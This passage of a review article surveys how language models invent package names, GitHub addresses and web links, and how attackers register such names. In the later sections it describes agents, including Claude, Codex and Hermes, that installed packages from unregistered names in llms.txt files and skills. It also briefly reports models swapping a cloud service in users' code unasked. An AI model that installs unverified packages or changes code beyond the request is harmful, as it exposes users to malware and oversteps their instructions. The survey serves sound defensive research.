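In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to set up monitoring for a program. It imported @opentelemetry/auto, which does not exist, and on the next line @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node, which does. The invented name is the beginning of the real one. This error is harmless because only the OpenTelemetry project can publish packages whose names begin with @opentelemetry, but most package names are not restricted in this way.

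#### Checking against the live registries

A list of package names goes out of date within days, and packages added after the list was made will look invented. Churilov therefore queried PyPI and npm data directly in November 2026, using two methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. For packages that existed, Churilov compared the creation date with the time of the model's response. A package created after the response counted as an invention that somebody had since registered.

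Churilov also removed Python names from the list of possible inventions if they appeared only in import statements and a public table linked them to real packages. The code was correct in these cases, but the registry check would have misjudged the names. Names that the model had also used in an install command stayed on the list, because pip would fetch whatever package has that exact name.

These checks, together with removing names that no registry would accept, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they removed 189 correct imports, 51 mentions of packages that already existed and 44 mentions of invalid names, leaving 1,098 invented mentions. The table covers only about 1,157 common import names, so rarer ones still count as inventions and the Python rates may be slightly too high.

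#### Refusals and the two rates

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per response, mainly because of its refusals. A refusal names no packages, so it lowers the rate per response without affecting the rate per mention. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's responses contained an invented name, which is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.4% but higher than the rates for the other two models.

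The rate per mention is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust a package name from GPT-5.4-mini, and the rate per response to a company that wants to know how many of its requests will return an invented name. However, a model can lower its rate per response simply by answering less.

Churilov counts any response without usable code as a refusal, including an empty one or the word "none". Such a response may have nothing to do with an unknown package, so these refusals don't measure abstention either. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the results for that model may not represent its normal behaviour.

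#### Comparison with 2024

The newer models' rates per mention are between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in Python and the commercial models' 5.2% average in 2024. The two studies collected package names differently, so these rates do not necessarily mean that models made no progress in two years. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists.

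Two patterns have also reversed since 2024. All five models now invent package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Prompts based on package descriptions now lead to more invented names than Stack Overflow questions do, whereas in 2024 nearly every model did worse on Stack Overflow. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's more varied ones, and that the description-based prompts, which are machine-written, are less like the models' training text.

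The change of method is another possible explanation. Some Stack Overflow questions need no package, so a model that had to name one was more likely to invent it. A prompt based on a package description, by contrast, calls for code that imports a particular library, whose import name may be hard to remember. Running both methods on the same models would show how much of the change is due to the method. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

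### Model size, language and task

The most striking change since 2024 is that the open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the commercial ones. Its rate of 4.80% falls between those of Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. However, the test included only one open model, and DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer version during the test.

Smaller open models still invent far more names than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* asked eight models, including smaller and larger members of three families, to recommend packages. From the smaller to the larger model, the rate of invented names fell from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Gemma and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen. These rates give more weight to prompts that drew long lists of packages, and for most configurations the rate for a typical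 prompt was lower. Even so, size clearly matters, and it may largely explain the gap between open and commercial models in 2024.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) also found that the rate of invented packages depends on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request is. It compared Python, JavaScript and Rust, and included both general models and models specialized in code. Models that did better on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, tended to invent fewer packages. The comparison between languages is less reliable because the study looked up import names in the registries without matching them to package names. This overstates the rate for languages in which the two names often differ.

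The same study separates natural inventions, where the model makes up a package name itself, from induced ones, where the prompt asks for code that uses a nonexistent package. The prompts with false package names in *Refusing the Impossible* are of the induced kind. A model could do well on one kind and badly on the other, because it has to remember a real name to avoid a natural invention and contradict the user to avoid an induced one. Spracklen's and Churilov's rates are almost entirely for natural inventions.

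Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Anthropic models, invented fewer names than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both of Churilov's measures, so size alone does not explain how often a model invents names. Few of the invented names were common to both models, so Haiku was not simply avoiding some of Sonnet's errors. The only explanation Churilov suggests is that the two models may have been trained differently after pretraining.

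### Names that several models invent

In a 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct package names invented by 16 models were each produced by only one model. This surprised them because several of the models belonged to the same families and had presumably learned from the same text.

Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Counting distinct names therefore makes the models' errors look more varied than a user would find them. Shared names also matter for security because an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

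The overlap between any two models is smaller. For each pair, Churilov divided the number of names that both models invented by the number that at least one invented. This ratio averaged 0.22 and was highest, at 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 are a single edit away from a registered package, and they account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. Some of these may be real names that the models got slightly wrong. But short names can also be close to a registered one by chance, since PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. 81 of the 104 names are within two edits of a registered one. A close match also does not show that the name is an error for the neighbouring package, because Churilov did not establish which package each program needed.

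Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models produce the same nonexistent package names. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and the companies all train on much the same public text. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. Ember, a framework for building web applications, has modules such as @ember/service that are part of its main package and cannot be installed separately. Four of the shared names are of this kind.

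It is also hard to say whether the four Ember names count as invented, because they are wrong in an install command but correct in an import statement. Churilov's table for correcting import names covers only Python, so some of the 148 mentions of these names may come from correct code. Those 148 are most of the 209 mentions of shared npm names, so the evidence that models invent the same JavaScript packages is weak. The evidence for Python is much stronger, with 2,490 mentions.

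### Popular libraries as defaults

Spracklen and colleagues found that models that named fewer distinct packages also invented packages at lower rates, and they suggest that models keep to a smaller list of well-known packages. This may reduce invention, but a famous package is the wrong choice when the task calls for a less common one.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested how strongly models favour famous libraries. They gave eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, 525 Python tasks that did not name the library used in the reference solution. The prompt told the models to use an external library, and each model answered each task three times. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, at least one response imported it. Counting a task on the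 basis of a single response raises the figure, and a solution that differs from the reference may still be good.

The researchers also asked for the opening code of five kinds of project, 100 times per model. For a web server, 88% of the responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer library that was gaining users faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, chose FastAPI slightly more often than Flask. In the benchmark tasks, pandas, the usual library for tables of data, appeared in 58%, and its newer rival Polars never appeared.

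Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks, which Twist and colleagues also take as a sign of low diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions use only 34. Comparisons between particular rival libraries are stronger evidence, as is a test of whether the models' code matches their own recommendations. When the models were asked to rank the best libraries for each project, their rankings matched their actual use to a statistically significant degree in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and project. For five projects where speed matters and Python is a poor choice, the models seldom recommended Python highly, but it was the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations. As with the models that could identify their own invented packages, the code these models wrote did not reflect the answers they could give to direct questions.

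*Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs* (Di Sipio, Di Rocco and Di Ruscio, 2025) finds the same preference, which it calls popularity bias and defines as recommending popular items that may be irrelevant to the task. Further training and a penalty on popular libraries made the recommendations more varied but did not remove the bias.

#### When a popular default is sensible

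A popular library often has better documentation and more users who can help, and models may also write better code with it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI built applications with different combinations of frameworks, without human help. The AI succeeded far more often with the dominant frameworks. With less common combinations, such as Svelte and FastAPI, many tasks took more than five attempts or failed. A user who just wants a working program may therefore be better off with the popular library, even if an expert would have chosen another.

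Newer agents sometimes write the code themselves instead of choosing a package, which leaves no package name to get wrong. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 2,430 open-ended requests, such as adding feature flags, which let developers switch parts of a program on and off. Custom code was the most common single choice and appeared in 12 of 20 categories. One product dominated some other categories. According to the *Tech Directory* from Amplifying, a commercial evaluator, which reports the same study, Claude Code picked Stripe in 91.4% of responses about payments and GitHub Actions in 93.8% of those about automated testing and release. Preferring Stripe is an error only if the project needs something else. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that the newer Claude Fable relies on outside vendors even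 less than earlier models.

#### Agents in existing projects

Models appear to use a wider range of libraries in real projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that five programming agents proposed to public projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, about a hundred times as many as any one model used in the benchmark tasks.

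But the projects probably account for much of this variety. The changes covered 1,832 repositories whose developers had already chosen libraries, and only 1.3% of the changes added a new package to a project's list of requirements. An agent that adds an import to a project built on Polars will naturally use Polars. When the agents added packages, they chose 1,119 different ones in 2,128 additions, which is better evidence that they don't keep to a short list of favourites, though much of that variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects.

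*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) separates the agent's preference from the project's influence, though it tests coding conventions rather than packages. Each task could be done in two ways, such as with different formats for the names of data fields. In projects without precedent, four agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they followed it in 359 of 360. If packages work the same way, a project's existing code can hide an agent's strong default, which can reappear when the agent starts a new project.

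### How much of this concerns substitution

All the rates in the studies by Spracklen and Churilov come from checking whether a package name exists. About 95% of the newer models' mentions passed, but the rates do not show how many of these named the package that the code needed. In a registry as crowded as npm, a model may sometimes have combined common words into a name that happens to belong to an unrelated package.

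The studies of library preferences concern real and famous packages, but they seldom show a model giving a wrong identifier. When the user has not named a library, pandas is a legitimate answer even if Polars would be better. It would be a substitution if the user asked for Polars and the model installed pandas.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises the closest result, which comes from 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the overshadowing law). They found that models favour particular cloud providers and sometimes replace the service in a user's existing code without being asked to. In these cases the model gave a different real service even though the right one was already in the prompt.

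Import names offer a cleaner test, because a program that imports a particular module usually needs one particular package. Spracklen and colleagues gave each model the code it had written and asked which packages the code required, but they checked only whether those packages exist. Comparing the models' answers with a table of import names, such as the one Churilov used, would give a first estimate of how often models name a real but wrong package. Download counts would then show whether the wrong packages tend to be more popular than the right ones.

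## Experiments with repository addresses and web links

Studies of package names rarely check whether a real name is the right one, but researchers can do this fairly easily with GitHub addresses. Users often give only a project's name, so a model has to recall the owner or search for it. Researchers can then compare its answer with the true address. Web links are harder to grade, and most studies of them check only whether the page exists.

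### Repository owners from memory

Spira and colleagues, who recorded the ohmyzsh error described earlier, asked six models from 2025 for the command that copies a repository, giving only the repository's name. The models had no search tool. The researchers asked each model 100 times about each of 15 repositories. Ten of the repositories were 2025 projects from GitHub's list of trending repositories. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018, and each had more than 180,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The table shows how often the answers were wrong.

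| Model | Recent repositories | Old, famous repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent repository, the model never gave the right owner. Spira and colleagues attribute this to training data and say the models were right only about repositories that existed before their training data ended. VoxCPM is a likely exception. It dates from the second half of 2025, yet Claude Opus 4.5 named its owner, OpenBMB, 77% of the time. OpenBMB also publishes MiniCPM and other models with "CPM" in their names, so a language model could guess the owner without having seen the repository.

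A repository being old enough does not ensure that models name its owner correctly, either. In a separate test, the researchers used a project from September 2024 that lets people use AirPods with other companies' devices. The right owner was among the five most common answers for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which gave it 2% of the time. As with database codes, accuracy probably depends on how often the full address appeared in the training text. The main comparison cannot show this directly, because the old repositories are also among the most famous on GitHub. Adding obscure repositories from 2015 would separate the effects of age and fame.

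Some of the names are also ambiguous. For example, several projects are called Kronos, and the request doesn't indicate which one the user wants, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable guesses.

### Copied names and famous owners

Spira and colleagues found three patterns in the wrong answers. Models often gave the repository's name as the owner's name, in 46–47% of the addresses from the GPT models, 15–38% from Gemini and 10–16% from Claude. In 34–64% of addresses, depending on the model, they named an existing account unrelated to the project. Up to 12% of responses contained a placeholder such as "username".

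An address with an existing owner can still be an invention, because the owner may have no repository of that name. The 34–64% figure therefore includes both substitutions and inventions, and the paper does not give separate totals for this test. In 27% of all answers about recent repositories, the owner's account did not exist, so those addresses were certainly inventions.

Two of the models' most common answers are clear canonical substitutions. One is Claude Opus 4.5's answer of ohmyzsh/ohmyzsh. The other is anthropics/anthropic-sdk-python, Anthropic's software kit for using its models from Python. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave this answer in 54% of runs when asked for a project whose name begins with "Claud".

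The paper lists the most frequent answer for each of the 60 combinations, which gives an idea of how typical these two cases are.

| Most frequent answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The owner is an exact copy of the repository's name | 15 |
| The owner contains part of the repository's name | 15 |
| The requested name under the account of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or Uber | 11 |
| The requested name under some other account | 7 |
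| The right address | 6 |
| A stand-in owner such as "username" | 4 |
| A different and famous repository | 2 |

Half of these answers take the owner wholly or partly from the repository's name, and only two are canonical substitutions, so a preference for famous strings can explain only part of the error. Copying the name is a sensible guess because many projects, such as ohmyzsh/ohmyzsh, have an account of the same name. A model that has learned this convention can compose an address without remembering any particular one, just as it can compose a package name from common words.

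More often, the model replaced only the owner with a famous one. In 11 combinations, it put the requested name under a large technology company's account. Most of these addresses presumably do not exist. For four of the ten projects, Claude Opus 4.5 named its own developer, Anthropic, more often than any other owner, in 30% to 100% of runs. Only one of the four project names resembles "Claude", so similar wording can't explain the other three.

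A substitution can also involve a less famous project. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran inside the programming agent Cursor CLI in the AirPods test, 29% of its answers pointed to OpenPods, an older AirPods app with a similar name.

A single address made up more than half of the answers in 26 of the 60 combinations, and at least 90% in 12 of them. Some of these addresses were correct, but for three projects GPT-5.2 copied the repository's name in at least 98 of 100 runs, so an invented address can be as consistent as the ohmyzsh substitution. Other combinations produced up to 91 different addresses in 100 runs.

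The researchers found a related error with skills, which are packaged instructions that give an AI assistant new abilities. They asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by their displayed names, ten times each. It used the right identifier in 13 of the 140 attempts and an unregistered one in the other 127. The researchers chose skills whose displayed names differ from their identifiers or contain a word that models tend to drop, so this error rate is not typical. The mechanism still resembles that of the copied owners, because the model derives an identifier from the name when it should look it up.

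### Coding assistants and the choice to search

A programming agent can avoid these errors by searching for the repository before cloning (copying) it. Spira and colleagues tested six models in Cursor CLI with the word "clone" followed by the project's name. On the recent repositories, two Gemini and two GPT models searched in 59–99% of runs and were wrong in 1.5–8% of their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no errors in 155 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and was right in all of those runs and none of the others. Its average error rate was 71.5%.

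Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, searched in 15% of 500 runs on the same repositories. It gave an address in 57% of the runs, and 82% of those addresses were wrong. Every correct address came after a search.

The researchers then varied the wording of the request in Cursor CLI, using three models and five recent projects. In this experiment, as mentioned earlier, 93.4% of addresses were right after a search and almost none were right without one. The researchers did not control which runs included a search, so those could have been the easier requests. That is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since nearly every model working from memory failed on the same kinds of project. The gap would be far smaller for old, famous repositories, which the models already know.

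Whether the agent searched depended on both the model and the wording. The table gives the results for the AirPods project, with 20 runs for each combination. The first number is the percentage of runs in which the agent searched, and the second is the percentage of wrong answers.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clone" and the name | 94 / 6 | 94 / 6 | 0 / 100 |
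| "I need to clone" and the name | 79 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 45 / 65 |
| "what's the git clone command for" and the name | 100 / 0 | 100 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
| "print a shell command to clone" and the name | 10 / 90 | 0 / 100 | 80 / 20 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 may have taken "print a shell command" as a request for text and "clone" as a task to carry out, which would call for more care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, so this can't be the general explanation. The question in the third row worked well for all three models on most projects, but it failed 47–55% of the time on one whose name several repositories share.

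Error rates also depend on the application, so a model's error rate alone is a poor guide to what users of a particular assistant will see. With Gemini 3 Flash and the AirPods project, a version of Cursor CLI from January 2026 searched in 5–15% of runs and never gave the right address. The April version searched in 95% of runs when told to "clone" the project, and its error rate was 5.6%. When told to "print" the command, it still gave a wrong address 90% of the time.

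Spira and colleagues also showed that attackers can exploit these errors, as the OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026) reports.

### Web links from memory

The test closest to the Rickroll cases is very small. In November 2024, the blogger whose informal experiments appear earlier asked GPT-4o for YouTube videos that it was likely to remember. Four of the links worked and one did not, so the model had retained several opaque codes. Uploaders had apparently changed a couple of the titles since, so checking a video's identity by its title can reject a correct code. As with the repositories, the form of the request mattered: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused direct requests for a link but gave a working, correctly labelled one when the blogger asked for code instead. A handful of links that the blogger expected the model to know can't show how often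 models get video codes right.

Login pages are easier to guess, because companies usually put their name in their web address. Netcraft, which sells phishing detection, asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands' websites. Alger (2025) reported the results that July in *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models*. The models gave 97 different domains, the part of a web address that an organization registers, such as example.com. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, 64 of these (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

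Only the last group consists of clear substitutions. Netcraft's figures do not support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand does not own, because it counted each domain once, no matter how often the models gave it. If a model gives the right domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its distinct domains are wrong but only 1% of its answers are. Netcraft also says that smaller brands, such as regional banks and credit unions, fared worse than global ones. That fits the theory that models recall frequent strings better, though Netcraft gives no separate figures for smaller brands.

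Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test in 2026. It sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses, 37% of which did not resolve. The researchers designed the prompts to draw out errors, for example by assuming that a service exists, and they too counted each address once, so the 37% is not an error rate for ordinary use either.

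The location of the errors within the address is the more useful result. In 49.7% of the failed addresses, the models had invented a page on a real domain. In 39.5%, they had invented a subdomain, such as "docs" in docs.example.com. Only 10.8% had an unregistered main domain. Models thus tended to get the part that many pages share right and invent the part specific to one page. The report's estimate of 250,000 unregistered domains is harder to accept, because 10.8% of the failed addresses is only about 87,000, and each address has only one main domain.

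The share of addresses that failed was similar at temperatures of 0.1 (35%) and 0.7 (33%), but rose to 43% at 1.5. Choosing the most likely tokens therefore does little to prevent invented addresses, and the same is true of package names.

### Links from chatbots that search

A chatbot with a search tool can copy a link from its results instead of remembering it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied how often such links fail in everyday use. They analyzed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated, and checked the links in replies for which the chatbot had searched. They classed a link as invented if the website reported that the page did not exist and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it.

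| Chatbot | Invented, among links from search results | Invented, among other links |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.0% of 159,580 | 1.0% of 8,930 |
| Claude | 1.1% of 5,409 | 3.1% of 259 |
| Grok | 0.3% of 1,943 | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.7% of 7,610 | No data |

The "other links" did not appear in the search results, so Amani and colleagues attribute them to the model's memory. A chatbot can't have invented a link that its search engine returned, so most of the supposed inventions in the first column are probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. The method therefore has a false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, and the low rates in the second column may partly be false alarms as well.

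ChatGPT's links from memory may fail so rarely because most of them lead to Wikipedia, which forms its addresses from its article titles. The links ChatGPT and Grok gave from memory led to more popular websites than the links in their search results did. We would expect this if models fall back on famous addresses, but a link to a popular site can also be the right one. Amani and colleagues did not test whether each page was the one the user needed.

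These results also leave out replies without a search, which are the majority. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Part of the variation comes from the instructions that companies give their models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, the older o4-mini searched for 478 of the prompts, down from 634 with its own. But GPT-5.3-chat never searched for more than 169, whichever instructions it had, so the model matters more than the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often here, whereas its predecessor searched least often in Cursor CLI. How often a model searches in one application evidently doesn't reliably predict how often it or its successor will search in another.

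Failure rates are higher for research reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links from ten systems that can search. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, and between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, which the researchers took as a sign that the links were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, an agent that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rates.

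Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that search once, with a combined rate of 10.7% against 4.8%. However, they tested only two such agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of the links. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than for most of the simpler systems, so the difference may be specific to Google's product.

Their test has the same weakness as Amani's, since a real page that the archive missed counts as invented. But about 110 of the links from four of the OpenAI models were dead, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If these had been real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have had copies of at least some. These models probably invented most of their dead links, even though they could search.

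In a second test with expert questions from 32 fields, Rao and colleagues found that the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The field mattered more for some models than others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, however, reports no invented links from the chatbots tested, which mostly cited well-known organizations and journals. Some of the links, particularly those to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had stopped working by the time the authors checked them.

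### Working links to the wrong page

A working link may still lead to the wrong page, as Lindy's did, and searching the web does not always prevent this. Netcraft reported that when someone asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the top link was an imitation of that page. The model had accepted a search result without confirming who owned the page, rather than recalling a famous address.

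In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often a working link supports the sentence it accompanies. They had 14 models write research reports using web search, and used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and 81–96% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39–77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported only 48% of its claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 77%.

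The true rate of support may be higher. When a passage ended with a citation, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every preceding sentence without its own citation, so some claims may have failed because the citation was meant only for a later sentence. They also marked a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain. Both choices can lower the scores even when no wrong link has replaced the right one. A link to a page on the right topic that lacks one fact is also a much milder error than a link to a music video in place of a tutorial.

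As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool uses, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links stayed above 92% throughout, so a link checker would have missed almost all of the decline. The researchers suggest that a model with many pages in its context mixes up which fact came from which page. If so, a model that searches no longer has to recall a page's address, but it still has to match each claim to the right page.

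## What has happened on public registries

Models invent package names and often repeat them, so an attacker who registers such a name could reach the people and agents that install it. There is much less evidence that attackers do this.

### Slopsquatting and typosquatting

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, and Andrew Nesbitt with popularizing it on Mastodon. The word combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting", an older attack in which someone registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for people to mistype it. Durnas's article *What is Slopsquatting?*, from the security company Aikido, gives the example of crossenv, which an attacker published on npm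 in 2017 to catch people who wanted cross-env. npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. That rule does little against slopsquatting, because a name a model makes up need not resemble that of any real package.

The two attacks overlap. More than half of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented are one edit away from the name of a registered package. An attacker who publishes malware under such a name could be counting on people's typing errors, models' errors or both, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the package alone.

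Attackers can't register every invented name, because PyPI and npm both block some names, though neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov asked PyPI's security team and Socket, a software security company, which names on an earlier version of the shared list an outsider could register. PyPI's rules left 41 of more than 100 Python names available, and Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were available.

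### A list that became public by accident

Churilov sent that list to PyPI and Socket on April 29, 2026, and accidentally uploaded it to a public repository the next day. It stayed there until November 7, and another user's copy is still online. Most of the other names the models invented had never been public, so the accident created a natural experiment. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

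Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before checking the registries, so the results could not influence the choice of comparison. The closest match for the published names was a set of 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After sorting both sets by length and frequency, Churilov compared 87 published names with 101 unpublished ones. Two of these names had been registered, both from the unpublished set.

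Churilov concludes that publication had no detectable effect and that the data exclude an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. That limit depends partly on the two registrations in a small comparison group. Compared with all 2,178 unpublished names, the published names could still have had a registration rate up to 4.2 points higher, or almost five times the usual 1%. Churilov calculates that the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads, and more than half of the names on it were unavailable to outsiders. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that publication did not lead many attackers to register names, but it could easily have missed a few.

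Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models gave them, 25 had been registered about six months later, 22 on PyPI and 3 on npm. The rate was about 1% for both published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). Half of the registrations of unpublished names came within 89 days, and the quickest took 13 days.

One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. The publisher of one described it as a name reservation, and the other was the only registration from the published list. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, so the number of malicious packages could in principle range from 1 to 23.

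We can also infer little about motive from a registration. A name that a model suggests will often seem plausible to a programmer starting a new project, and some researchers reserve names to keep attackers from using them. The experiment had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model suggests, so we can't tell whether 1% in six months is unusually high.

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had since removed the malware. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models keep suggesting them. But npm now holds the 13 npm names, so an attacker can't simply claim them again. The original attackers may have chosen the names as misspellings of popular packages, without considering language models, and the models may have learned some of them from text about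 the malware. The finding is a good reason to check a model's suggestions, but it is weak evidence that anyone has practised slopsquatting.

### Names that researchers claimed first

Some researchers have registered an invented name and counted the downloads. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security asked several models 2,500 programming questions and looked for package names that they repeatedly made up. One was huggingface-cli, for a tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The real tool is an optional part of the package huggingface_hub. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. According to Durnas, the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the faulty command to install huggingface-cli into the instructions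 for one of its public repositories.

The 30,000 downloads overstate how many people a model misled. Many companies' automated systems reinstall every package each time they rebuild a program, so one faulty line can produce downloads for months. Some users probably followed Alibaba's instructions, and others may have guessed the name, because huggingface-cli was also the command that ran the real tool. Still, the demonstration showed that a package with an invented name could reach many machines without promotion.

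The second case shows more clearly how such a name spreads. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of Aikido, describes searching for instructions that used npx with the names of packages nobody had published. The npx command downloads an npm package if necessary and runs it. One name that kept coming up was react-codeshift, apparently a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools that rewrite code automatically. Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, and published an empty package. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained the name.

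Eriksen traced all of them to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 machine-written skills for AI assistants to one repository. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies that kept the file in the same place. One user had pasted it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The figure of 237 therefore reflects one invented name that was copied many times. An agent that loads the skill reads the wrong name in its instructions, so even a model with a perfect memory for package names could have made the same mistake.

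The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first-day downloads to automated mirrors and security scanners, which typically download a new package 60 to 100 times and then stop, and the later ones to agents carrying out the skill. That is plausible, but the download counts would be the same if people had followed the instructions themselves. Eriksen writes that "nobody got pwned", meaning that nobody's computer was taken over.

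### Unclaimed names in documentation

Copied instructions are also the problem in the largest field test so far, by security researchers at Pandex. The test concerned llms.txt, a file that websites use to give information to language models and agents. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files, two thirds of them generated by website plugins. On software companies' sites, the file often includes commands for installing the companies' products.

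The researchers examined more than 8,000 of these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. On 120 of the domains, or about 2%, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 237 faulty references. Eriksen's count of repositories is also 237, but this is a coincidence.

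The researchers then registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when someone installed them. The first report came after four minutes. TechRadar writes that a Fortune 500 company's systems installed a package within an hour and that a few dozen more installations followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents that installed the packages.

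This is stronger evidence about installation than Eriksen's download counts, because each package reported when it was installed, but it is weaker evidence about invented names. A reference can be wrong because a company renamed or abandoned a package or mistyped its name, and neither article gives the share of references that a language model made up. Most of the installations could therefore have begun with an ordinary human mistake. The agents then ran a command from a file without checking who had published the package.

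Tom's Hardware also reports that the researchers found one reference that someone had already exploited with real malware. If a first-hand account confirms this, it was an attack through documentation for agents, though a model may not have invented the reference.

### Reports of real attacks

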